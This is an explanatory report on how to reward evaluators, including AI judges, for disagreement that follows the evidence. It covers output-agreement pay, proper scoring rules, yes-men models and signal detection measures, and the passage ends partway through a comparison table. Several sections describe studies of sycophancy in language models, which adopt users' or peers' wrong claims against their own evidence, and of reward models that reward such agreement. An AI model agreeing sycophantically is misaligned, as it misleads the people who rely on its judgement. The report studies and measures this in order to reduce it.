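# Paying evaluators for useful disagreement: contribution-based rewards, reputation and gaming

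## What the scheme has to achieve

Journals send papers to referees, software firms hire outsiders to look for security holes, and AI developers use one language model to grade the answers of another. They all want an independent judgement but may not get one, because a reviewer often gains by agreeing with the client or with the other reviewers. A scheme for paying evaluators is meant to remove that gain by tying money, or influence over the result, to how much a reviewer's judgements and criticisms improve the group's answer. The ideas behind these schemes come mostly from economics and weather forecasting, and more recently from machine learning.

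Suppose a company asks five reviewers whether a piece of software is sound. Each answers "sound" or "faulty" without seeing the other answers, and earns a $10 bonus for matching the majority of the other four. A tie counts as a match for either answer. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) analyses this rule, which it calls "group output agreement", as a way of paying crowd workers. Four reviewers find nothing. The fifth finds a fault and is 90 per cent sure it is real. Because the fault is subtle, she thinks each of the others has only a one-in-five chance of catching it. She also thinks none of them would report a fault that isn't there.

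Given those beliefs, she earns $1.63 on average by saying "faulty" and $9.76 by saying "sound". Even if she were certain of the fault, saying "faulty" would earn her only $1.81, because the bonus depends on what the others noticed. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove more generally that rules of this type draw out what the participants know in common, not what one of them knows alone. The company wanted to pay for knowledge like hers, of a fault that one reviewer has seen, but its bonus rewards her for keeping it to herself.

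Changing the bonus would not be enough. If she had said "faulty", the vote would have gone four to one and the company would have shipped the software anyway. Giving her reason could have prevented this, because an engineer could have checked it.

The following terms have the same meaning throughout this report. The company is the *principal*, which commissions the evaluation, sets the rewards and uses the result. Each reviewer is an *evaluator*, and so is an AI system that does the same job. The *aggregate* is the group's combined judgement, which is a majority vote in this example but is often an average. An *objection* is a stated reason to think that the work, or the group's current judgement, is wrong. It is *upheld* once a later check or a judge finds it correct. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, once somebody can check it. *Sycophantic agreement* is agreement that an evaluator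 gives, against their own evidence, to please or match others. The fifth reviewer's verdict of "sound" would be a clear case.

### Agreement that the evidence justifies

A reviewer can change her mind without being sycophantic. Suppose the company shows the fifth reviewer the other four answers, all "sound", and lets her revise her own. She starts at odds of 9 to 1 that the fault is real. A colleague who would catch such a fault one time in five says "sound" with probability 0.8 if it exists and always says "sound" if it doesn't, so each "sound" multiplies her odds by 0.8. Four of them bring the odds to about 3.7 to 1, a belief of 79 per cent, so she should still object. If such a fault would be conspicuous enough for each colleague to catch it four times in five, each "sound" multiplies her odds by 0.2. Her belief then falls to about 1.4 per cent, and she should drop the objection. Giving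 way would look the same in both cases, but it would be sycophantic only when the fault is hard to spot.

A change of mind should be judged by what the evidence supported at the time. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the eventual outcome is the wrong standard for judging a single change of mind by a language model, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can happen to be true. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *BASIL*, where their measure counts a shift as sycophancy only to the extent that it exceeds what the other person's opinion justifies as evidence.

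The distinction matters because crude cures for sycophancy also remove the good kind of agreement. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions together with a claim about the answer, which was right half the time, and varied who made the claim. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same claims came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus adopted them only 27 per cent of the time and Sonnet 98 per cent. A principal who selected evaluators purely for not giving in would have picked Opus, which also ignores good corrections.

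The opposite failure is contrarianism, which is disagreement that also doesn't depend on the evidence. A reviewer who calls every program faulty will catch every fault, but if one program in ten is faulty, nine in ten of her objections are wrong, and the company learns nothing from them about which programs are faulty. Automatic agreement is equally uninformative. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who tests a hunch on a chatbot that picks its examples to fit the hunch. People who treat those examples as independent evidence get no closer to the truth on average, however carefully they reason.

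Disagreement is useful when it follows the evidence, and groups seem to need some of it alongside a willingness to be persuaded. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, had language models debate questions with known answers. On commonsense questions, two copies of Llama 3.3-70B debating each other scored slightly below a single copy working alone (83.7 against 85.0 per cent). When one copy started out right and the other wrong, they failed to both end up right 86 per cent of the time. The researchers then instructed debaters to be more or less agreeable. In debates without a judge, groups of only very agreeable debaters did worst, and groups that mixed agreeable and stubborn debaters did best. These are instructed personalities on quiz questions, so the finding is only suggestive for paid reviewers, but it counts against simply rewarding dissent.

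### Independent and shared errors

The fall from 90 to 1.4 per cent relied on the assumption that the four colleagues had each looked for themselves. If all four had copied the output of one scanning tool, their answers would count as a single answer of "sound", and the fifth reviewer's belief should fall only to 64 per cent. How far she should yield to a majority and how valuable the aggregate is both depend on how independent the reviewers are.

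Suppose that five reviewers estimate how many hours a repair will take, and their errors are +12, −9, +5, −10 and +7. They miss by 8.6 hours on average, but the average of their estimates is only 1 hour too high because the errors largely cancel. If all five use the same outdated checklist, which adds 20 hours to every estimate, the average is 21 hours too high. Adding a hundred more reviewers who use that checklist would remove most of the 1-hour error but none of the 20 hours the checklist adds.

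An evaluator's *contribution* is the change in the aggregate's accuracy from including that evaluator, and it can differ a good deal from the evaluator's own accuracy. Suppose a sixth reviewer, who has never seen the checklist, guesses 30 hours too low. That guess is less accurate than those of four of the five other reviewers, but including it cuts the group's error from 21 hours to 12.5. A sixth reviewer who used the checklist and made no other mistake would cut the error only to 20.8 hours.

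Statisticians express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of independent votes. For k evaluators whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine evaluators count as nine votes when φ = 0 and as one when φ = 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Their majority was right on 72 per cent of items, compared with about 94 per cent in Kohli's simulation of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their votes were independent. However, the "correct" answer was the majority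 view of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators split. Some of what the models share may therefore be a way of reading the sentences, and not strictly a mistake.

Other data support the same conclusion, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model scored 90.5 per cent, although at least one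 of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The 98.4 per cent overstates what the group knew, since with 15 models one will sometimes be right by luck. Still, the majority outvoted correct answers often enough to make the panel less accurate than its best member.

A principal who relies on language models gains little by adding more similar models, and has reason to give a lone objection more weight than a single vote.

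### Scoring a stated probability

If reviewers can answer only "sound" or "faulty", the principal can't tell a reviewer who is 90 per cent sure of a fault from one who is 55 per cent sure. Asking for a probability would be better, but the payment must then give reviewers no reason to misstate it. This problem arose early in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well instead of studying the weather, and he proposed a score meant to remove the temptation.

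The *Brier score* is the squared error of a stated probability. If an evaluator states a probability q that the fault is real, the loss is (1 − q)² when it is real and q² when it isn't, and lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The form used here, now the usual one for yes-or-no questions, runs from 0 to 1.)

Take an evaluator who believes 0.7 and is free to state any q. The expected loss is

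0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

Nothing can be done about the 0.21, which comes from the evaluator's real uncertainty. The other term is zero only at q = 0.7.

| Stated probability | Loss if the fault is real | Loss if it is not | Expected loss at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

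A *proper scoring rule* pays the most on average when the evaluator states the probability it really believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well, as is true of the Brier score. Many reasonable-looking rules are not even proper. Suppose the principal charges the distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, without squaring it. An evaluator whose belief is 0.7 then has an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a false claim of certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that a proper score generally stops being proper when someone rescales it against a reference forecast, as meteorologists commonly do.

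Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report has the highest expected payment, but the margin may be small. Suppose the company pays $10 × (1 − loss). An evaluator who believes 0.7 expects $7.90 for reporting 0.7 and $7.80 for reporting 0.6. Softening the bad news costs her only ten cents, which she may well accept if she hopes the client will hire her again. The rule makes honesty the best policy only with respect to the money it pays out, so the principal also has to worry about whatever else the evaluator stands to gain.

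### The decisions left to the designer

The Brier score compares one evaluator's probability with a known outcome. The company with five reviewers still has to decide what to reward. If it pays only for accuracy, four reviewers can copy the best one and earn well while adding nothing. Paying reviewers for being different would encourage them to disagree for the sake of it. Paying for contribution seems right, but contribution is harder to calculate.

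The scheme must be able to verify whatever it rewards. An engineer can confirm a software fault in an afternoon, but a forecast may take years to check, and some questions never get a settled answer. The company might check every case, check a random few, or only compare the reviewers' reports with one another. The last option brings back some of the problem in the opening example. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) shows that when a scheme compares each report with just one other, evaluators can earn more by all giving the same answer than by all being honest, even if the scheme makes honesty worthwhile for each of them individually.

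Designers also have to choose between rewarding reviewers with money and with influence. A bonus affects what a reviewer says next time, while a larger *weight*, meaning a larger share of influence on the aggregate, affects what the group concludes, even if the reviewer never hears about it. Either reward attracts people who want it without earning it. They may pad a review with trivial objections, sign up under several names, or have a colleague plant a fault for them to "find".

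Most of the theory assumes that evaluators respond to reward. In the model in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016), for instance, those who earn less imitate those who earn more, and everyone's accuracy becomes known after the event. Real reviewers also care about their colleagues and about finishing on time, so they may not do what such results show the incentives encourage.

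It is less obvious what counts as a reward for an AI system, since a language model has no use for money. The reward can be a training reward, a number that the training process uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. It can also be a weight in the aggregate, or selection for future work. These last two don't change the model. They improve the result by giving better evaluators more influence, and they change behaviour only if developers build their next models to win the work.

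For training, scoring rules carry over almost unchanged. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as a forecasting model's entire reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the more common practice of giving a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which pays a lucky guess as much as knowledge. They had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the Brier loss on that confidence from the reward. One might fear that the model would learn to give answers it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, and so collect a perfect Brier score. It has no reason to. An answer with a chance p of being right, honestly labelled, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the likelier answer always pays more. (With a logarithmic score in place of Brier's, the fear would be justified: an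 honestly labelled even chance would earn about −0.19, less than the zero for an answer sure to be wrong.)

On one set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate was 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after training with a proper scoring rule. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent respectively. On six other sets of questions, which the model had not trained on, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.21. The experiment used one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and questions with known answers, but it does show an AI evaluator responding to a proper scoring rule roughly as expected in theory. Damani and colleagues could then use the stated confidences as weights when they combined several of the model's answers into one.

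## Measuring sycophantic agreement and finding its cause

A client who suspects that reviewers agree too readily needs to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it. New pay rules can help if the old ones rewarded agreement, but they will do little for a language model whose training had already made it agreeable.

### Pay that depends on matching the principal

Prendergast's (1993) *A Theory of "Yes Men"* uses an economic model to show that a boss can create yes-men just by trying to get people to work. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the steps in words. Suppose a boss needs an estimate, such as how many hours a repair will take, and has a rough figure of his own. A worker can produce a better one, but only with effort. If nobody will ever learn the right answer, the boss can check her estimate only against his own, so he pays her more the closer her estimate is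 to his.

This works as long as she has no idea what he thinks. Her best guess at his figure is then the same as her best guess at the truth, and working harder brings her closer to both. Once she learns something about his opinion, the two guesses differ.

Suppose her own estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 hours and the boss's figure has one of 6. In conversation she also picks up a hint of his figure, which typically misses it by 3 hours. The errors are independent, and nobody knows anything else about the repair. Her estimate is 40 hours and the hint is 28. Her most accurate answer is 38 hours, with five-sixths of the weight on her own estimate, but her best guess at the boss's figure is 30, with five-sixths of the weight on the hint. If her pay falls with the square of the distance between her report and his figure, she will report 30.

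The boss can't simply correct for the slant. Even if he knows exactly how she mixes the two numbers, he doesn't know how far the hint misled her, and working back from her report to her own estimate multiplies that error by five. Combining her slanted report with his own figure reduces his typical error from 6 hours to 5.6, whereas an honest report would reduce it to about 2.7.

A flat fee would remove her reason to slant the report, but also her reason to work. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In the repair example, the company might do this by asking the worker for both her estimate and the hint, then calculating the best-paying mixture for her, so that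 she would gain nothing by misstating either. But the company would have to know how reliable each number is, and she would lose nothing by misstating both in ways that offset each other.

A post on Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. If the model fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until their staff had reported, yet they usually make them plain. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses too, who take disagreement between a manager and his staff as a sign that the manager is incompetent. Some managers will therefore have reasons to resist hiding their opinions, even though it is an easy remedy.

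People can feel pressure to agree even without a bonus for matching. *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, presents a model in which competition for promotion is enough to make employees agree too much with their supervisor, particularly when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. A freelance reviewer who hopes for repeat business faces much the same pressure.

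### Pay that depends on matching other evaluators

A principal with several evaluators can compare their reports with one another instead. *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for testing language models. Participants deposit digital tokens, run a standard test on a model with their own hardware, and report the score. To prevent copying, each participant first publishes a scrambled fingerprint of the score combined with a random number. They reveal the score only after the deadline, and the system checks that it matches the fingerprint.

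The pay depends on how close a score s comes to the median M of all the scores. Each participant receives a weight

w = exp(−(s − M)² / 2σ²),

and the participants share 100 tokens in proportion to their weights. The width σ is between 1 and 1.5 times the median distance of the scores from M, so the rule becomes stricter when the scores lie close together.

Suppose five participants report 80, 81, 82, 83 and 90. The median is 82, and the median distance from it is 1. With σ = 1.5, the first four receive 13.6, 26.6, 33.2 and 26.6 tokens, and the fifth receives almost nothing. If she had reported 82, she would have received 24.9. She would receive the same amount for reporting 90 whether she made a careless mistake or noticed that the other four had used a faulty script that marked correct answers as wrong.

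The rule makes some sense for its intended use. Yang and colleagues found that on a set of programming problems, a model's score varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1.67 points, while the scores of the ten leading models on the public ranking had a standard deviation of only 0.91. If such variation is mostly independent noise, the median is a good estimate and distance from it is a fair sign of a bad run. They report a standard deviation as low as 0.28 under their system. However, the experiment ran each test under ten combinations of hardware and settings, so it tests the averaging, not how strangers behave when their pay depends on the median. Averaging ten independent runs alone would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about three.

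A rule like this causes problems when a principal applies it to opinions. The fingerprints keep participants from seeing one another's answers, but participants can still guess what most people will say. The fifth reviewer in the opening example needed only to make that guess to earn $9.76 instead of $1.63. The formula also doesn't work as written when the verdicts are "sound" or "faulty". If four of five verdicts match, the median distance is zero, so σ is zero too. Replacing σ with any small positive value would leave the dissenter with nothing.

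### Training that makes a model agreeable

A language model may defer to others even when its verdict earns it no reward. Developers commonly train language models using scores from a *reward model*, a second model that rates answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions, adding a line in which the user suggests an answer. When a reward model had originally favoured the right answer, a wrong suggestion made it switch in 11.7 to 86.9 per cent of cases, depending on the reward model and question set. A language model trained on such scores will sometimes receive a higher reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

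The bias is also hard to remove. The researchers located a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated agreement with the user from disagreement, and cancelled it. On one set of questions, one reward model's switching rate fell from 54.5 to 30.2 per cent, but on another set, a different model's rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent. These figures are for reward models, not finished evaluators, but the problem also occurs in finished products. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy, an episode *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites.

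A sycophantic model may well have the right answer available. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed a user's stated opinion through the layers of a model. They found that a few "attention heads", components that move information from one part of the text to another, pick up the opinion early and bias the answer the model retrieves. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. It should have had less effect if the models had agreed only because they lacked the right answer.

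A company can separate the possible causes by changing one condition at a time for a randomly chosen group of evaluators. If verdicts drift towards the client's opinion only when evaluators can see it, the company can hide that opinion. If the drift shrinks under a flat fee, the pay rule is at least part of the cause. If a language model adopts an unsupported opinion from its instructions even though nothing rewards it for agreeing, the cause is probably its training. A different bonus scheme will then help only if it changes how developers train the model or which model the company uses.

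### Verdicts before and after an influence

All these comparisons need a way to detect deference, and reading the reviews is not enough. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compared the reasoning that language models wrote with and without a prompt that pushed them towards an answer. Length, vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment barely changed.

The alternative is to record each evaluator's verdict twice, first when the evaluator has judged alone and again after they have seen the opinion of the client or of colleagues. Where the principal knows the right answers, it can calculate two rates. The *right-to-wrong rate* is the share of initially right verdicts that become wrong, and the *wrong-to-right rate* is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right.

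Suppose a reviewer judges 200 programs and gets 160 right. After seeing her colleagues' verdicts, she abandons 24 of her 160 right verdicts (15 per cent) and corrects 20 of her 40 wrong ones (50 per cent). Her accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent, even though she corrected a larger share than she abandoned, because she started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. The rates alone would suggest that seeing her colleagues' verdicts helped her, so the principal should report the counts as well.

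Some of those 24 verdicts might have changed anyway, because people and language models can both answer differently when asked the same question again. To measure this, the principal can ask about some programs a second time without showing any opinion. If 4 per cent of right verdicts turn wrong on these programs, only 11 of the 15 percentage points are due to the colleagues' opinions.

The principal also has to decide which opinions to show. If colleagues are usually right, an evaluator who always copies them will have an excellent wrong-to-right rate. It is better to assign the displayed verdicts at random, some right and some wrong, and to tell evaluators truthfully how reliable the verdicts are, since that determines how much they should defer. Giving reasons for only some verdicts shows whether evaluators respond to the arguments or only to the disagreement itself.

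### Experiments with groups of AI agents

The debates between language models that Yao and colleagues studied follow this pattern. Their measure of failure, "disagreement collapse", counts every debate in which the models start out disagreeing, with at least one of them right, and don't all end up right. The 86 per cent collapse rate for two copies of Llama therefore includes debates in which the two remained split, so it overstates how often the right one gave in.

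Adding a judge, another model that had to pick one debater's answer, cut the rate for the two Llamas from 86 to 41 per cent. Part of the fall comes from the definition, since a judge can't leave a question open. The result is also only 9 points better than tossing a coin between one right and one wrong answer, which would fail 50 per cent of the time. Debate did help in some settings. On harder exam questions, one copy of Qwen3-32B scored 66.5 per cent alone, and three copies debating without a judge scored 72.1 per cent.

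To find out whether sycophancy caused the failures, Yao and colleagues had another language model read the debates and rate how far each debater echoed the others without reasoning of its own. On the commonsense questions, this rating correlated at 0.90 across their settings with how often debaters abandoned right answers. That figure probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers told the rating model to look for changes of answer that lacked independent reasoning, so both measures partly record the same switches. Telling debaters to be more or less agreeable had only a small effect on the commonsense questions, where the accuracy of two copies of Qwen stayed between 82.0 and 83.9 per cent.

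In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models defer to a user and how that deference spreads through a group. Six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters received exam questions, each with a user's incorrect claim about the answer. Each model first judged on its own whether the user was correct, then saw the other models' judgments and could change its own over several rounds.

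Before the discussions, the researchers scored each model's sycophancy on separate questions. One score measures how often a model endorsed the user's claim on questions where it chose a different answer when asked neutrally. In some discussions, each model saw a ranking of its peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often with the best version of the ranking than without one. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points. Accuracy rose over the rounds with rankings but fell without them, as wrong agreement spread.

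The rankings also reduced the influence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Without them, about 20 per cent of the other models' changes of position followed the Llama, the share expected if five peers had equal influence. With them, its share fell to about 15 per cent.

Because the user was always wrong, a model that called every claim "incorrect" would have had a perfect score. Mentioning sycophancy at all may have made the models more suspicious, which could only help them in this experiment. Kasprova and colleagues partly control for this by including random rankings, which helped less than the real ones. But their experiment can't show how often the same models would have rejected correct claims.

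The sycophancy scores have the same weakness. Kasprova and colleagues see an advantage in needing no answer key, only the positions of the model and the user. This works only if the principal already knows that the user is wrong. If users were sometimes right, the scores would also penalise a model for accepting good corrections.

### Deliberately inserted errors

To measure both kinds of mistake, the principal needs some cases with a known fault and some without. The software company could take programs it has already checked thoroughly, insert one fault into a random half of them, and mix them all into the reviewers' ordinary work. A *hit* is an objection that identifies the inserted fault. A vague complaint about a faulty program shouldn't count, or reviewers could score hits without finding anything. A *false alarm* is an objection to a clean program that doesn't survive a check. The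 check is necessary because reviewers sometimes find a real fault that everyone had missed, and the company should then remove that program from the clean set.

The inserted faults should range from obvious to subtle. If every reviewer finds all or none of them, the test can't show any difference. They should also resemble the faults that programmers make, since a reviewer might otherwise become good at spotting artificial ones.

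The company can also use the exercise to test for sycophancy by attaching a note to a random half of the programs, both faulty and clean, saying that the client considers the program ready to ship. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the inserted faults without the note and 55 per cent with it, the client's opinion has lowered the detection rate by 15 percentage points. The two groups of programs are otherwise alike, so neither the difficulty of the faults nor the skill of the reviewers can explain the gap. The same design works for AI reviewers, with the advantage that the same model can review each program with and without the note, since it won't remember having seen the program before.

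### Better discrimination or more objections

Paying for objections will usually produce more of them, including some correct ones, so a rise in correct objections doesn't show that reviewers have become better at telling faulty programs from sound ones. *Signal detection theory* separates this ability from the readiness to object. It assumes that each program raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, that this level is higher on average for faulty programs, and that she objects whenever it passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound programs, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages, and a high c means that she objects reluctantly.

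*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas for a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) = 0.25 and z(0.1) = −1.28. The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally for faulty and sound programs. They fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers usually replace 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of programs.

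Suppose reviewers on a flat fee catch 60 per cent of faults and object to 10 per cent of sound programs. The company then introduces a bonus for each upheld objection, and the reviewers now catch 80 per cent of faults but object to 25 per cent of sound programs. The last row of the table shows what a real improvement might look like.

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
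| Flat fee | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Bonus for upheld objections | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Same hits, no extra false alarms | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The bonus has not improved discrimination at all. Reviewers now mention suspicions that they used to keep to themselves.

That may still be worthwhile. Among 1,000 programs of which 100 are faulty, the company now catches 80 faults instead of 60, but it also checks 225 false alarms instead of 90. It makes nearly seven wasted checks for each additional fault it catches, which is reasonable if the fault would bring down a hospital system but excessive if it would misplace a button. But the company might have got the same result without a bonus by asking reviewers to mention anything suspicious.

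The wording of a request can shift a language model's criterion a lot. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether changes meant to affect only a model's readiness to give an answer leave its sensitivity unchanged. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons, while d′ changed by 0.10 on average and shifted reliably in only three. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, more than the bonus in the table did, and changed d′ by 0.16. A principal who compares AI reviewers before and after a change should therefore keep the instructions identical and give little weight to a gain in d′ of 0.1 or 0.2.

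The two measures can also show how a reviewer gives in to pressure. A reviewer might normally have a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but catch only 40 per cent of errors under pressure from the client. If she is withholding only her weakest objections, her false-alarm rate should fall to about 1 per cent, and d′ stays at 2.12. If she is dropping half of her objections regardless of their strength, her false-alarm rate falls only to 5 per cent, and d′ falls to 1.39. Encouraging her to object more readily could undo the damage in the first case, but in the second it would not stop her from ignoring her own evidence half the time.

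### Repeating the measurement after the scheme starts

Reviewers may improve for reasons unrelated to a new pay scheme, such as practice, better tools or easier programs. To allow for this, the company should measure all its reviewers first, then move a random half to the new pay and keep the rest on the old pay. After a few months, it should measure everyone again, using fresh programs with the same mix of inserted faults. The effect of the scheme is the change in the group on the new pay minus the change in the group on the old pay.

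For example, d′ rises from 1.53 to 1.95 under the new pay and from 1.50 to 1.80 under the old. The scheme accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.42 gain, because reviewers on the old pay gained 0.30 without it. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the scheme with the full 0.42. Similarly, if the right-to-wrong rate falls from 15 to 6 per cent under the new pay and from 14 to 11 per cent under the old, the scheme accounts for 6 of the 9 percentage points.

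Even these differences may be due to chance. With 400 faulty and 400 clean programs behind each of the four values of d′, the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the company couldn't tell it from zero. The uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers supply most of the judgements. A company with only a few dozen test programs will detect only large changes in sensitivity. It would do better to pool its results over several periods than to adjust the scheme after each one.

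Reviewers who see one another's verdicts should be in the same group, because a colleague on the new pay may influence what the others are willing to say. The company should therefore assign whole teams at random, which again requires more reviewers.

With AI reviewers, the company has to keep the version of the model fixed, or an update by the developer could look like an effect of the scheme. If the scheme uses rewards to retrain the model, the company can compare a copy trained with the new reward to one trained with the old. If the scheme only gives better models more weight, each model's own hit and switching rates should stay the same, and any improvement has to appear in the hits and false alarms of the group's combined verdict.

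## Choosing whether to reward accuracy, rarity or contribution

If a company that rewards agreement instead paid reviewers only for being right, they would all have the same reason to look at whatever predicts the answer best, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers have also proposed rewarding reviewers for being right when few others are, or for improving the group's answer.

### How pay affects what reviewers look at

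Suppose every program has an even, independent chance of passing each of four checks. The main check counts double, and a program is sound if its passes outweigh its failures. Each of several hundred reviewers has time for one check per program and votes "sound" if the program passes it. The main check is wrong only when all three minor checks give the opposite result, so it is right about seven programs in eight. A minor check is right about five in eight.

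If the company pays a fixed bonus for each right vote, reviewers who run the main check earn the most and the others copy them. Eventually everyone runs the main check, and the group is right 87.5 per cent of the time, no more often than one reviewer alone.

Suppose the company divides a fixed sum among the reviewers who were right. Minor checks become more attractive, because a reviewer who is right when most are wrong gets a large share. The copying stops when all four checks pay equally, with about 72 per cent of reviewers on the main check and 28 per cent on the other three. The group is more diverse, but its verdicts don't change because reviewers using the main check still outvote the rest.

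A stricter rule pays reviewers only when they are right and fewer than half of the others are. Whenever the main check misleads, the 28 per cent who use the minor checks get a bonus and the 72 per cent who use the main one get nothing. Reviewers therefore switch to the minor checks until fewer than half remain on the main one. Those using the minor checks can then outvote the rest when all the minor checks disagree with the main one, and the group is always right.

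Mann and Helbing compare these three rewards on a larger scale, taking the fixed and shared versions from Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, information, and emergent collective accuracy*. In their model, an outcome Y depends on n factors, each of which is +1 or −1:

Y = sign(β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ).

Here βᵢ is the importance of factor i. Each agent watches one factor and votes as it indicates. If a share ρᵢ of the agents watches factor i, the group's verdict is

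Ŷ = sign(ρ₁x₁ + … + ρₙxₙ),

which is always right when the shares are proportional to the importances. Agents who earn less copy those who earn more, so a factor gains watchers when they earn more than average. The table gives the outcomes with 10,000 factors, where z is the share of agents who cast the same vote.

| Reward for a right vote | Formula | Where attention settles | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
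| Fixed | 1 | Almost entirely on the most important factor | About 51% |
| Shared | 1/z | On the most important tenth of the factors | About 65% |
| Minority | 1 if z < ½, otherwise 0 | On all factors, in proportion to importance | Near 100% |
| None, with attention spread evenly | – | Equally on all factors | About 80% |

The model's assumptions imply the 51 per cent figure for a group that follows only the most important factor. More surprisingly, sharing the reward does worse than spreading attention evenly with no reward. Mann and Helbing suspect that traders in stock and prediction markets, which pay in much the same way, neglect many small clues for this reason.

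The choice of reward matters less when there are few factors to consider. With fewer than ten, all three schemes gave accuracies above 90 per cent. Minority rewards also kept their lead in finite groups facing up to ten times as many factors as agents, but this result assumes that each agent switches to whatever earns the largest reward. Moving the cut-off from half to 40 or 60 per cent always reduced accuracy.

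A minority bonus, however, pays nobody once the group is always right. Mann and Helbing expect agents to move on to unsolved problems then. A company that wants its reviewers to stay would also have to pay them a basic fee.

### A reward for voting against one's own belief

The near-perfect accuracy depends on several assumptions. The answer must eventually become known, so the model doesn't apply to questions of taste or to claims that nobody will check. The main simulations also assume that the factors are uncorrelated. In a supplement, Mann and Helbing argue that the ideal division of attention remains stable when factors are correlated, as long as their total correlation grows more slowly than their number. A panel of similar language models may not meet this condition, because their errors overlap so much.

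The most troublesome assumption for a principal is that agents vote as they observe. Mann and Helbing's agents choose what to observe but always report it truthfully, whereas a paid reviewer can also misreport what they see.

Suppose a reviewer knows that the other four have said "sound" and is 70 per cent sure that they are right. She can earn a minority bonus only by saying "faulty" and being right, which she thinks has a 30 per cent chance of happening. There is no penalty for being wrong, so she would say "faulty" even if she thought the chance of a fault was only 1 per cent.

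The next table compares her expected pay with that of the reviewer in the opening example, who was 90 per cent sure of a fault that her colleagues had probably missed. The shared pot is $50, or $10 each if all five are right. Each of the other bonuses is $10.

| Bonus for | 90% sure of a hidden fault: says "faulty" | Says "sound" | 70% sure that a known majority is right: says "sound" | Says "faulty" |
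|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority | $1.63 | $9.76 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Being right | $9.00 | $1.00 | $7.00 | $3.00 |
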